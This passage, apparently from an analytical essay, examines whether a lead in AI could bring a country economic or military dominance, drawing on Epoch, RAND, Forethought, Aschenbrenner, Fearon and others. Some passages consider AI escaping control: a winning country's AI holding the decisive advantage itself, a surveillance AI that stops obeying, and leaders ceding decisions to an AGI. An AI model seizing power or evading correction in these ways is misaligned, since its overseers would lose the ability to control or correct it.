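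The quickest way to close a gap is to steal the leading model's weights. The weights are a file, so a thief who copies them has the model without paying to train it. But the thief still needs chips to run it, and doesn't automatically get the methods for building the next one.

A slower way is to train on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation and which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about four billion tokens, or pieces of text, are enough to pass on much of what DeepSeek's R1 can do, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. Much smaller copies perform worse. R1 scored 80 percent on a competition mathematics exam, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a company get close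 to the frontier with several times less computing power.

Followers also read published research and hire people who know what worked. Once they know something can be done, they stop wondering whether to try. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Learning from leaders in these ways may be why the gap between them and followers tends to open and close in cycles. On a composite of four tests from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 40, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94, close to GPT-4o's 95.5.

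Computing power favours the leader. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch argues that a new technique closes such a gap only if it helps the poorer company more. If both companies learn to train twice as efficiently, the richer one still has ten times as much effective computing power. Published research helps both, and staff move in both directions, often towards the companies that pay best. Even a follower that understood a new method the day it was released might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

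Distillation helps the follower, but Epoch doubts that it makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. American export controls help maintain that shortage, though Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and China may eventually make enough of its own. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years and is much less sure after that.

Secrecy can also lengthen a lead. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives rivals no outputs to copy, and they may not even learn that such a model is possible. But the company also gives up the revenue that would pay for the next model.

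### A six-month lead at five times the speed

Whether AI does AI research may matter more than any of this. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, uses estimates that better software doubles what developers get from the same chips about every six months, and that automating the research could make this doubling three to six times faster.

Suppose two companies have the same number of chips, one is six months behind the other, and automation makes research five times as fast. The leader's AI takes over the research today, when the leader's software is twice as good as the follower's. The leader's software then doubles in quality every 1.2 months, while the follower's keeps doubling every six months until its own AI takes over, six months from now.

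If returns don't diminish, the leader makes five doublings in those six months while the follower makes one. The leader was already one doubling ahead, so it is now five ahead, and its software is 32 times as good as the follower's. Then the follower speeds up too, and the ratio stays at 32.

Now suppose good ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling after the takeover takes twice as long as the one before. The leader's first takes 1.2 months, the second 2.4, the third 4.8 and the fourth 9.6. After six months, its software has doubled only two and a half times and is 5.7 times as good as the follower's. The follower then gets the quick early doublings while the leader is on the slow ones, so the gap closes.

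In the last column of the table, the leader also stops for three months at the start to work on safety, and the follower doesn't stop at all.

| Months after the leader's AI takes over | Leader's advantage, no diminishing returns | Leader's advantage, diminishing returns | Diminishing returns and three months on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 6 | 32 times | 5.7 times | 3.4 times |
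| 12 | 32 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 24 | 32 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

Without the stop, the follower reaches every level exactly six months after the leader, whether or not returns diminish. But the gap in capability widens while the leader is improving faster and narrows once the follower is.

Stopping for safety cuts the lead to three months. When returns diminish, the leader loses little by stopping, because most of its advantage would have disappeared within a year anyway. Without diminishing returns, it loses far more, ending up 5.7 times ahead instead of 32. If AI also speeds up safety research fivefold, three months of that research would equal fifteen months of ordinary work, though that may still not be enough.

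The example leaves out copying, which would also shorten the lead in time. If engineers needed four months to work out a rival's method, and the rival made 20 months' worth of progress in the meantime, the method would be out of date. But a follower with capable AI could use it to help with the copying. How much copying helps would then depend on how far the follower's AI is behind the leader's.

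### Decisive economic advantage

Better software makes a country permanently stronger only if the advantage reinforces itself. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage. An early lead in AI sets off feedback that keeps widening the gap in productivity and income, until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The definition doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so even a small lead may be decisive if it grows every year, and a large lead that shrinks every year is not.

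Sytsma models two economies and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. Three loops can widen these gaps. In the first, AI improves AI, so a bigger lead in quality produces faster progress. In the second, the deployment flywheel, use improves AI. The more X-rays an AI reads, for example, the more corrections it collects from radiologists, which make it better and lead more hospitals to buy it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback, which may be an early sign of this loop. In the third, income from AI buys chips and data centres, which allow more use and bring in more income.

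Imitation and saturated markets pull the other way. When chips are plentiful and AI isn't improving itself, the flywheel wins if

βρ > λₓλ_z

where β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology widens its use, and the two λs are the yearly rates at which the gaps in technology and use would otherwise close. In Sytsma's flywheel scenario, both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the right-hand side is 0.04. Both β and ρ are 0.9, which makes the left-hand side 0.81, and the leader pulls away. In a scenario where AI progress hits a wall, the left-hand side is only 0.005 against 0.0625, and the follower catches up.

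A shortage of chips can stop the leader from pulling away. Another of Sytsma's scenarios has a β of 0.2, a ρ of 0.4 and gaps that would close at 0.15 a year. With unlimited chips the leader would pull away, since β times ρ is 0.08, which is more than the square of 0.15, or 0.0225. But the leader can't deploy AI without hardware to run it, so the outcome depends on how quickly it turns income into chips. Under the scenario's assumptions about that rate, the forces widening the gap come to 0.01 and those closing it to 0.015, so the lead stays limited. If the leader reinvested enough, the shortage would protect its lead instead. A country with 100 times its rival's income that spent a tenth of it on hardware would be spending ten times the rival's entire income.

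Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs the economies converged. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest the gap kept growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average only 30 percent richer at the end.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for the strength of AI's self-improvement. He drew values evenly from a range with about five-eighths of it positive, so most runs started with an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The hardware loop caused 80 of the 82 gaps that arose without an intelligence explosion, and the flywheel caused the other two. Anyone who thinks self-sustaining improvement is unlikely should expect far fewer runaway leads.

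Sytsma tried head starts of three, six, 12 and 24 months, and the share of runs that converged stayed close to 20 percent. But when money could flow quickly into new capital, the share ending in a hundredfold gap rose from 46 to 62 percent as the head start lengthened. A longer head start widened gaps that were already growing, without stopping others from closing.

What the follower can do about the lead also depends on whether AI improves itself. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own, with a package that restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its research. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Acting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent.

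Several of the model's assumptions favour the leader. AI can replace human labour completely, it does what its operators want, and nobody responds with force. The rate of catching up is also constant, though a follower might copy faster the more there is to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that in that case the gap could end up very large but finite, instead of growing without limit.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

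Sytsma's two economies don't trade except through flows of capital. Trade matters a great deal in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative. The essay examines whether the leader in AI could end up with nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Today, if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Forethought expects AGI to make bigger economies grow faster, because a country could turn output into labour by building robots and computers, and the extra labour would produce more output. Its essay illustrates this with the equation Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k determines the speed of growth. If one country starts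 with an output of 2, another with 1, and k is 0.01, the larger is six times the size of the smaller after 40 years and 51 times after 49. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it can describe only a phase that ends when growth meets physical limits. Forethought concedes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Even if growth does accelerate, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else, because the others can trade among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it tried to grow on its own, the other three quarters could outgrow it. Forethought thinks the United States could pass half, since a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take its share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

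No country is self-sufficient, either. If America cut off trade, it would have to recreate the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, among much else. Forethought replies that if losing trade cut every country's output to a third, America would keep its share of world output and, with output doubling every year, could recover quickly. That assumes the loss would hurt every country equally, which seems optimistic for a country whose AI depends on imported machines.

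The spread of technology is the objection Forethought takes most seriously, and it is probably the best reason to doubt the whole argument. An American AI would be worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. American companies would compete to sell their AI to, say, a German manufacturer, and the AI would teach the manufacturer's staff to build better robots. Those robots and the factories that built the next generation of them would be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid many of its companies' most profitable sales. Forethought thinks this would take a very large, coordinated effort, most plausibly by a group of allies extending today's chip controls against authoritarian states, or by a small group that had seized power in America.

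Members of such a bloc would have a reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A common ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country could stop its own regions from breaking away. But a small ally has good reason to worry about being left behind in a second split.

Forethought also thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might acquire $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has roughly $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake the rest of the world before its monopoly ended nine months later, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI is closer to one doubling a year, though according to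 a later note to the essay, faster growth is more plausible after an intelligence explosion.

Even a country with 90 percent of world output might not keep that share, because others could catch up once its technology reached the limits of what is physically possible. Forethought suggests the country could keep its advantage by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would stay ahead even after others matched its technology, as long as nobody could take what it had claimed.

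## Whether one side could come to dominate all the others

A country that outgrew the rest of the world would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. The boldest case for racing is that superintelligence would let whoever built it first overpower everyone else, including those rivals, within a few years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. The paper distinguishes it from the view that people will lose control of superintelligence, and from the view that AI will replace many workers without upsetting the balance of power.

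### What domination would mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" their holder "to achieve complete world domination". For domination to be complete, the holder has to be able to defeat all the others at once, including any alliance they form against it.

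Military superiority falls far short of world domination. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but it can't remove Kim Jong Un without consequences no president would accept. Hegemony also falls short. A hegemon writes most of the rules and wins most of the disputes, but other large countries keep their armies and can refuse it on the matters they care about most. America was a hegemon after the Soviet Union collapsed. When Dario Amodei writes of an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand, he seems to hope for permanent hegemony rather than world domination.

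A singleton goes further than either. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls matters such as taxes and the division of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom would also count a moral code if it spread everywhere and people enforced it on one another.

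A decisive strategic advantage is an ability and a singleton is an arrangement, so either can exist without the other. A country might be able to conquer the world but choose not to. Governments might form a singleton by treaty even if none of them could conquer the rest. A racer would form a singleton by gaining the advantage and then using it to stop anyone else from catching up.

### The case for racing to it

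Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known version of this case in Situational Awareness. He argues that superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, working on weapons day and night. They might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, an army that began with horses and rifles would have tanks within a couple of years, supersonic jets and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and stealth aircraft soon after that, while its enemy still had horses and rifles.

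Aschenbrenner points out that an advantage can be decisive without being godlike. In 1991 Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, with well-prepared defences and about as many troops and tanks as the coalition it faced. The coalition's equipment was perhaps 20 or 30 years more advanced, with guided bombs, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

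Losing such a race might also be irreversible. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might change sides in a coup or revolt, but a dictator with superintelligence could have robots that always obey. Aschenbrenner also argues that a big lead is the safest way to build superintelligence. A country can stop for six months to check that its AI is under control if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. Someone who believes all this can sincerely think that racing is cautious.

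The argument needs four things to be true:

- Superintelligence produces far better weapons and strategy.
- The leader can build and field those weapons before its rivals catch up.
- The weapons defeat nuclear retaliation.
- The leader is willing to use them, or at least to threaten to.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* also separates the argument into premises, starting with the modest claim that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. By the time such technology exists, rivals' armies will have changed and they will probably have AI of their own, so imagining superintelligence against today's armies makes the claim too easy to accept.

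### Better weapons, built in time

The first premise is the easiest to believe. The most thorough sceptic of the whole argument, the political scientist James Fearon, mostly grants it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), which RAND published. Fearon accepts that AGI could make drones, targeting and hacking much better, but sees some limits to its use in strategy. If a general chooses between two lines of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, no intelligence can predict the choice, because it doesn't have the information. It also can't predict how a war will unfold over months, because too many small events affect the result. A superintelligence could still prepare for both lines of attack, so these limits would reduce its advantage but not remove it.

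Fearon also complains that the debate sets no limits on what superintelligence can be assumed to do. If one side may credit it with any power that physics allows, that side can imagine a way around every defence, and planning becomes pointless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Nobody before modern medicine could have described a virus, but biological weapons turned out to be real. Their argument is a good reason to worry about superintelligence but a weaker reason to race for it, since a government that did so would be staking its survival on a weapon that nobody can yet describe.

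The second premise is weaker. The coalition in 1991 had spent decades designing its weapons, manufacturing them and training people to use them. Suppose an American superintelligence designs a sensor in January that can detect any submarine within 20 miles. The navy needs 50,000 of them across the Pacific, and factories and ships will need three years to make and lay them. If China has superintelligence by the following January, it has two years to design a quieter submarine or a device that jams the sensor. Fearon adds that every new weapon requires thousands of small decisions by people and organisations that want different things, and that cleverness alone doesn't speed up those decisions much.

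Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories and then more robots. But Situational Awareness still says it would take "a matter of years" for older militaries to become hopelessly outclassed, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. His second answer is that a lead of a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the leader could use superhuman hacking to shut down its enemy's forces. This is the strongest argument for the second premise, because a software attack doesn't require new factories.

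Even then, one side would need a large lead in capability to dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI at capability level 30 might dominate AI at level 15 but not at level 29. If so, a rival only slightly behind would be safe, and stealing from the leader would help it stay that close. AI companies are at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out the best-equipped governments. Aschenbrenner agrees that the laboratories are losing secrets, which is why he wants much tighter security.

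AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* sets out the common objection that those slightly behind will join forces against the leader, though its title contradicts it. A leader could be well ahead of each rival and still not be ahead of all of them together.

### Defeating nuclear retaliation

Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The Gulf War therefore tells us nothing about the third premise, on which the case for domination mostly depends.

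A country has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a country can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The stronger side used to win most wars. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a risk of catastrophe, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. To avoid the risk of retaliation, an AI-enabled attacker would have to destroy the enemy's weapons before launch, stop them in flight, or prevent anyone from giving the order to launch. It would probably need to do some of each at the same time, because the first attack would alert the enemy's remaining forces.

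Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy. An attacker would have to find every one on patrol and follow it closely enough to sink it before the crew could fire. Missing one would ruin the plan, since a single submarine can carry enough warheads to hit a dozen cities. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to find even the quietest submarines. The defender could respond with decoys that sound like submarines. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the three big nuclear powers could put theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships couldn't hunt them.

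Mobile launchers are trucks that carry and fire missiles. A satellite may spot one, but if it drives at 40 miles an hour and the attacker's missile takes half an hour to arrive, it can be 20 miles away by then. Aschenbrenner's solution is to have millions of mouse-sized drones already in place, ready to sabotage the launchers on command. The defender can build dummy trucks, keep some bombers in the air, and store spare weapons deep underground. The attacker then has to combine radar, satellite and acoustic data into one correct picture of what is real and where it is, a task called sensor fusion. Fearon cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues from theoretical computer science that no computer, however good, could do this well enough for a first strike. Results of that kind usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so a superintelligence might do very well with approximations. But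 the defender can make the case harder by adding decoys, and a first strike leaves little room for approximation.

Missile defence would have to deal with whatever survived. Aschenbrenner mentions Iran's attack on Israel with some 300 drones and missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent. That rate was very good against ordinary explosives, but if all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining three could have destroyed three cities. He expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The other side could respond with missiles that change course at random and with decoys that outnumber the interceptors. It could also stop relying on missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs into countries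 that try hard to keep them out, so Fearon asks why a government couldn't smuggle in small nuclear bombs and hide them near their targets. Ukraine has already smuggled attack drones deep into Russia and used them against airfields.

Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, a first strike destroys each with a probability of 95 percent, and defences stop 90 percent of the survivors. On average one warhead gets through, and the chance that none does is about 37 percent. If the first strike and the defences are each 99 percent effective, the chance that none gets through is about 98 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is not foolish to believe that combining a very good first strike with very good defences might nearly eliminate the danger. The calculation assumes that each failure is independent of the others. If one new kind of decoy fooled every sensor, dozens of warheads could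 survive together.

An attack on command systems would be quicker to prepare. A superhuman hacker might block the order to fire, or the radio links that carry it. Governments already keep much of this equipment off outside networks and could isolate it more strictly. Submarines and mobile launchers need radio signals, but Fearon would be surprised if good encryption and printed tables of random codes couldn't protect those signals. Blocking an order would also only delay retaliation, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before anyone repaired the links. A government that feared this kind of attack could make retaliation less dependent on orders. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of the decision, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It would protect their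 deterrent but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

Fearon says he has no answer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the officers and leaders who control nuclear weapons, though he doubts those weapons would then be among our five worst problems.

None of this can be fully rehearsed. An air traffic system can improve through millions of flights, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy who is trying to hide what matters. Even if the president had an AI estimate that the plan was 98 percent likely to succeed, nobody could check whether the true figure was 98 or 40.

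The best reply to Fearon is that a leading country might strike before its rival had built the countermeasures, many of which don't exist yet. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and expects the threatened country to respond, at some cost and danger to everyone. Much then depends on how much warning that country gets. Dummy trucks and coded tables are old technology that a government can order more of without AGI, but it needs to believe the threat is real a few years before it arrives.

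The evidence so far favors Fearon's view of AGI and the earliest superintelligence. We can be much less confident about systems far more advanced than those. Rendall and colleagues say that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That may be right, but it gives a government no way to tell whether it has the advantage it has been racing for.

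If the third premise fails, the leader could still be very powerful. It might win wars against countries without nuclear weapons, or take disputed territory that its rival doesn't much care about. But to make its lead permanent, it would have to stop its rival from building superintelligence. The rival would probably regard its own AI programme as a vital interest and risk nuclear war to protect it.

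### Whether the leader would use it

Fearon thinks there are few circumstances in which a government would see a disarming attack as worth the risk. Gwern Branwen recalls that America refused to attack Moscow even when only America had nuclear weapons, which supports Fearon's view.

Aschenbrenner doesn't propose an attack either, but a deal that America would offer China once an American victory was clear. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on who may build what. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes America can reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and can then intimidate China's government or overthrow it without unacceptable losses.

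The Chinese government might also doubt the promise. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it difficult to resist the temptation to use its power. China would be giving up the means to defend itself in exchange for a promise that the other country could break whenever it liked. It might accept if it had no alternative, but it would have good reason to look for one while there was still time.

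### The danger on the way

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' premise that superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else. China and Russia would then have as much to fear from an American project as America has from a Chinese one. A state that expected to lose its deterrent for good might decide that attacking was less dangerous than waiting. It could hack the data centres, hit them and the chip factories with conventional missiles, or even use small nuclear weapons, and hope that America wouldn't retaliate with full force. On the same premise, it would have to attack before the superintelligence was ready.

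Katzke and Futerman see three ways a leader might avoid this. Its rivals might not realise how much superintelligence matters, but then they wouldn't be racing for it and the leader wouldn't need to either. The leader might keep its project secret, though it is hard to hide giant data centres, their electricity supply, and the movements of well-known researchers. Or the rivals might think they have a good chance of winning, but then the race is close and the leader can't spare any time for safety. America loses its lead if China can steal its research, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack.

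Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, a war could still start this way. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. A president who wrongly thinks China is six months from disarming America will behave much like one who is right.

It is uncertain how likely such an attack is. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but players don't face the real consequences of war. Rendall and colleagues argue that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and that cyberattacks might not do enough damage to stop a project. They also find it hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks like ordinary computing.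 On the other hand, America risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion would look much less ordinary. Mueller adds that if China preferred to follow and copy, as Gwern imagined, bombing the laboratories would destroy what it hoped to steal.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger and expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous". His remedy is a longer lead, but a two-year lead that gives America time to make its AI safe also gives China two years to see that it is losing. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, offers a different defence of speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI when nobody knows what anyone else has, so a fast and open race might be safer than a slow and murky one. Her argument is weaker if AGI does bring domination, because openness would then show the losing side when to attack.

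The racers also reply that the alternative, a treaty, wouldn't hold. In the 1980s America and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few hundred more. If both had disarmed completely, the same few hundred would have given the country that cheated an overwhelming advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement on superintelligence would be like complete disarmament, because a country that cheated would need only a few months' head start to gain such an advantage.

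Katzke and Futerman answer that a country would gain less by cheating than this argument implies. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0, because a lone racer still risks war and loss of control. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, since each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. With these numbers, if a country thinks there is a probability p that its rival is holding back, it expects 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, so the agreement would hold even if inspectors could miss a great deal.

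But this result depends almost entirely on the 2. As in the model by Abraham and colleagues, a bigger prize changes the answer. With 12 in place of the 2, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The dispute is therefore about how likely a country is to survive its own victory, and two governments may disagree on that. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, America sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If America regards a Chinese superintelligence as just as bad as losing control of its own, it will build. To change that decision, a treaty would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10 percent.

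Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank the outcomes differently. After allowing for the dangers and for doubts about whether the winner would dominate, they score racing alone at 3, the same as mutual restraint. If the rival races, joining in scores 1 and holding back scores 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their scores show only that it is no longer strictly dominant. A country does equally well either way if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so the slightest doubt about the rival would still favour racing. Their case rests on the further claim that a country's choice affects its rival's, and on using cooperation or deterrence to influence what the rival does. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues doubted that China was racing to superintelligence.

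If the racers' premises are right, loss of control is also more likely. For one country to overtake every army and every other AI before anyone can respond, its systems have to improve extremely fast. Katzke and Futerman point out that engineers would then have the least time to test whether their methods of control still work. A country might therefore win the race but lose control of its AI, which would hold the decisive strategic advantage in the country's place.

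### Whether a winner could be removed

A leader that did not disarm its rivals would be in an unstable position, because the rivals would still have nuclear weapons, a strong motive to catch up, and perhaps bombs hidden in the leader's ports.

A true singleton might last much longer. Bostrom suggests it could be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. Governments today fall because of revolts, coups, invasions, or long decline while their neighbours prosper. Robots that always obey would stop revolts and coups, and a singleton would have no neighbours to invade or outperform it. It would matter a great deal who inside the winning country gave the orders.

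That stability is both the attraction of a singleton and the main objection to it. Today, when a country adopts a disastrous economic policy, some of its people leave, others see that life is better across the border, and new ideas eventually arrive from abroad. If a singleton made the same mistake, people would have nowhere to go and nothing to compare it with. For this reason, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. A singleton could also do some things that separate states can't, such as ending arms races for good. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that some kind of singleton would eventually form, but warned that creating one by force while other powers were still strong could do great harm.

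New technology could still undermine one side's dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to eventually let people build advanced AI without giant data centres. At first, a ruler could prevent a rival superintelligence by watching a few hundred data centres. Later, the ruler might have to watch every office with a rack of computers, or ban the research that made those computers so capable. Either would require a great deal of surveillance, and AI would have to do most of it.

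The ruler would then depend on that AI for as long as the arrangement lasted. Its intent alignment would have to survive every upgrade and every change of leader. If the AI stopped obeying, the ruler would have no allies to call on, because the victory was meant to leave nobody else strong enough to resist.

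## What a leader could do with its lead

A leader that can't safely disarm its rivals still has a period in which nobody else has AGI. Suppose an American company, working with the government, builds AGI eight months before China does. The president then has roughly seven choices. Some of them combine well, but they all need the same computers and must fit into the same eight months, and a few rule each other out. For example, hacking China's data centres would make it hard to sell China a licence soon afterwards.

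### Leaving the rival alone

The easiest choice is to use the AGI for economic growth. This requires no hard decision from officials, so a government would probably do it by default. If the American economy, at roughly $30 trillion a year, grew by 10 percent instead of 2, it would produce about $2.4 trillion more that year. China would buy what access it could, copy what it saw and finish its own AGI. The two countries would then probably settle into a standoff, with America somewhat richer than before. America would become dominant only if the early growth reinforced itself, as it does in many runs of Sytsma's model.

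In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) raise the possibility of doing this on purpose. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger of AI smarter than people and opposes racing to build it. They ask whether a country could gain a large economic advantage from AI that can replace human workers, without making the AI more capable, and then turn that advantage into stable control. This would require less alignment than superintelligence would, but eight months is very little time to outgrow the rest of the world.

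A second choice is to strengthen defences. The AGI could repair flaws in American software, design vaccines in advance and protect the power grid. This accepts that China will get AGI and tries to make that survivable, so it also leads to a standoff, though a safer one. China would have little reason to object to these measures and would probably do the same. It would have more reason to object to a missile shield, which would make it safer for America to strike first. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defence in general, because some weapons are much easier to make than to stop. A terrorist could release a virus in an afternoon, while a vaccine for eight billion people would take months to manufacture even if an AGI designed it in a day.

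The leader could also use its lead to work on safety, by keeping its AI at its present level while researchers check whether it is really under control. If the AGI is dangerous, this is the most valuable use of the eight months. But China would keep working during the pause, and may rush more and build a more dangerous AGI. America could give away its safety methods, and China might adopt them if they were cheap and Chinese engineers could check them. China would suspect a trick if a method made its AI slower or required American software.

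The lead may also be too short for safety work. Barnett and Scher warn that the key safety problems could take years or decades to solve, and that a country in a hurry will solve only the easiest of them and may never notice the rest. Safety work is only a temporary use of the lead, so the leader has to do something else afterwards. Barnett and Scher would like a national AI project to look for signs that its strategy is too dangerous and, if it finds them, to become the starting point for a worldwide halt. That would lead to a negotiated slowdown, provided the evidence convinced both the Chinese and US governments.

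### Acting on the rival

Sabotage would lengthen the lead. American hackers might corrupt the data a Chinese laboratory trains on, or damage the cooling in its data centres. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which American cyberattacks slow China's leading project by 25 percent and later by 40 percent. A 40 percent slowdown would stretch eight months of work to a little over 13. That is a useful gain, but the attacks would have to continue for as long as America wanted to stay ahead. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to America and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them.

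China would respond by isolating its data centres, attacking American ones, or both. If each side could slow the other, the result would be a standoff based on sabotage. If only America could do so, and could keep it up for decades, it would dominate. Before either outcome, China would have good reason to consider missile strikes.

An ultimatum is a faster way to seek the same result. America would tell China to stop its AGI programme and admit inspectors by a certain date, or face something worse. For this to work, China has to believe both that America would carry out the threat and that it would leave China alone if China complied. Both are difficult with a nuclear-armed country. China would also learn from the ultimatum how far behind it is and how long it has left. If China gave in, the result would be American dominance, even if the document was called a treaty. If it refused, the president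 would have to choose between going to war and publicly backing down.

The opposite approach is to share the technology in exchange for concessions. America might offer access to its AGI if China accepted inspections and limits on military AI. The offer is worth most at the beginning, when it would save China eight months of work, because seven months later it would save only one. A government that wants to bargain should therefore do so early, although that is also when it will be most tempted to wait and see how far ahead it can get.

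China would probably take the technology and keep to the deal for as long as that suited it. It would worry that America might do the same. Barnett and Scher think firm commitments to share the benefits of AI are probably not technically feasible, and suggest softer ones, such as reserving computing power for the other side. Trading in small steps, such as a month of access for a month of inspections, would help because neither side would ever have much to gain by walking away. Sharing leads to coalition governance if China gets a say in how the AI is run, and to a negotiated slowdown if the two countries agree only on limits.

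### Letting the AI decide

A president who dislikes all these choices can ask the AGI to pick one. The president would be asking only for advice at first, but may soon be handing over the decision. If the AGI's advice proves right about the economy, a hurricane and an election within a few months, few officials will want to overrule it on China. China's leaders would feel the same pressure once they had their own AGI, because a committee that meets weekly can't keep up with an opponent that revises its plans every minute.

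This choice could lead to any of the four end states, or to one that nobody has thought of, depending on the AI's aims. It requires far more alignment than enjoying the growth does, because a flaw in those aims would affect the whole settlement and nobody could correct it.

### Pivotal acts

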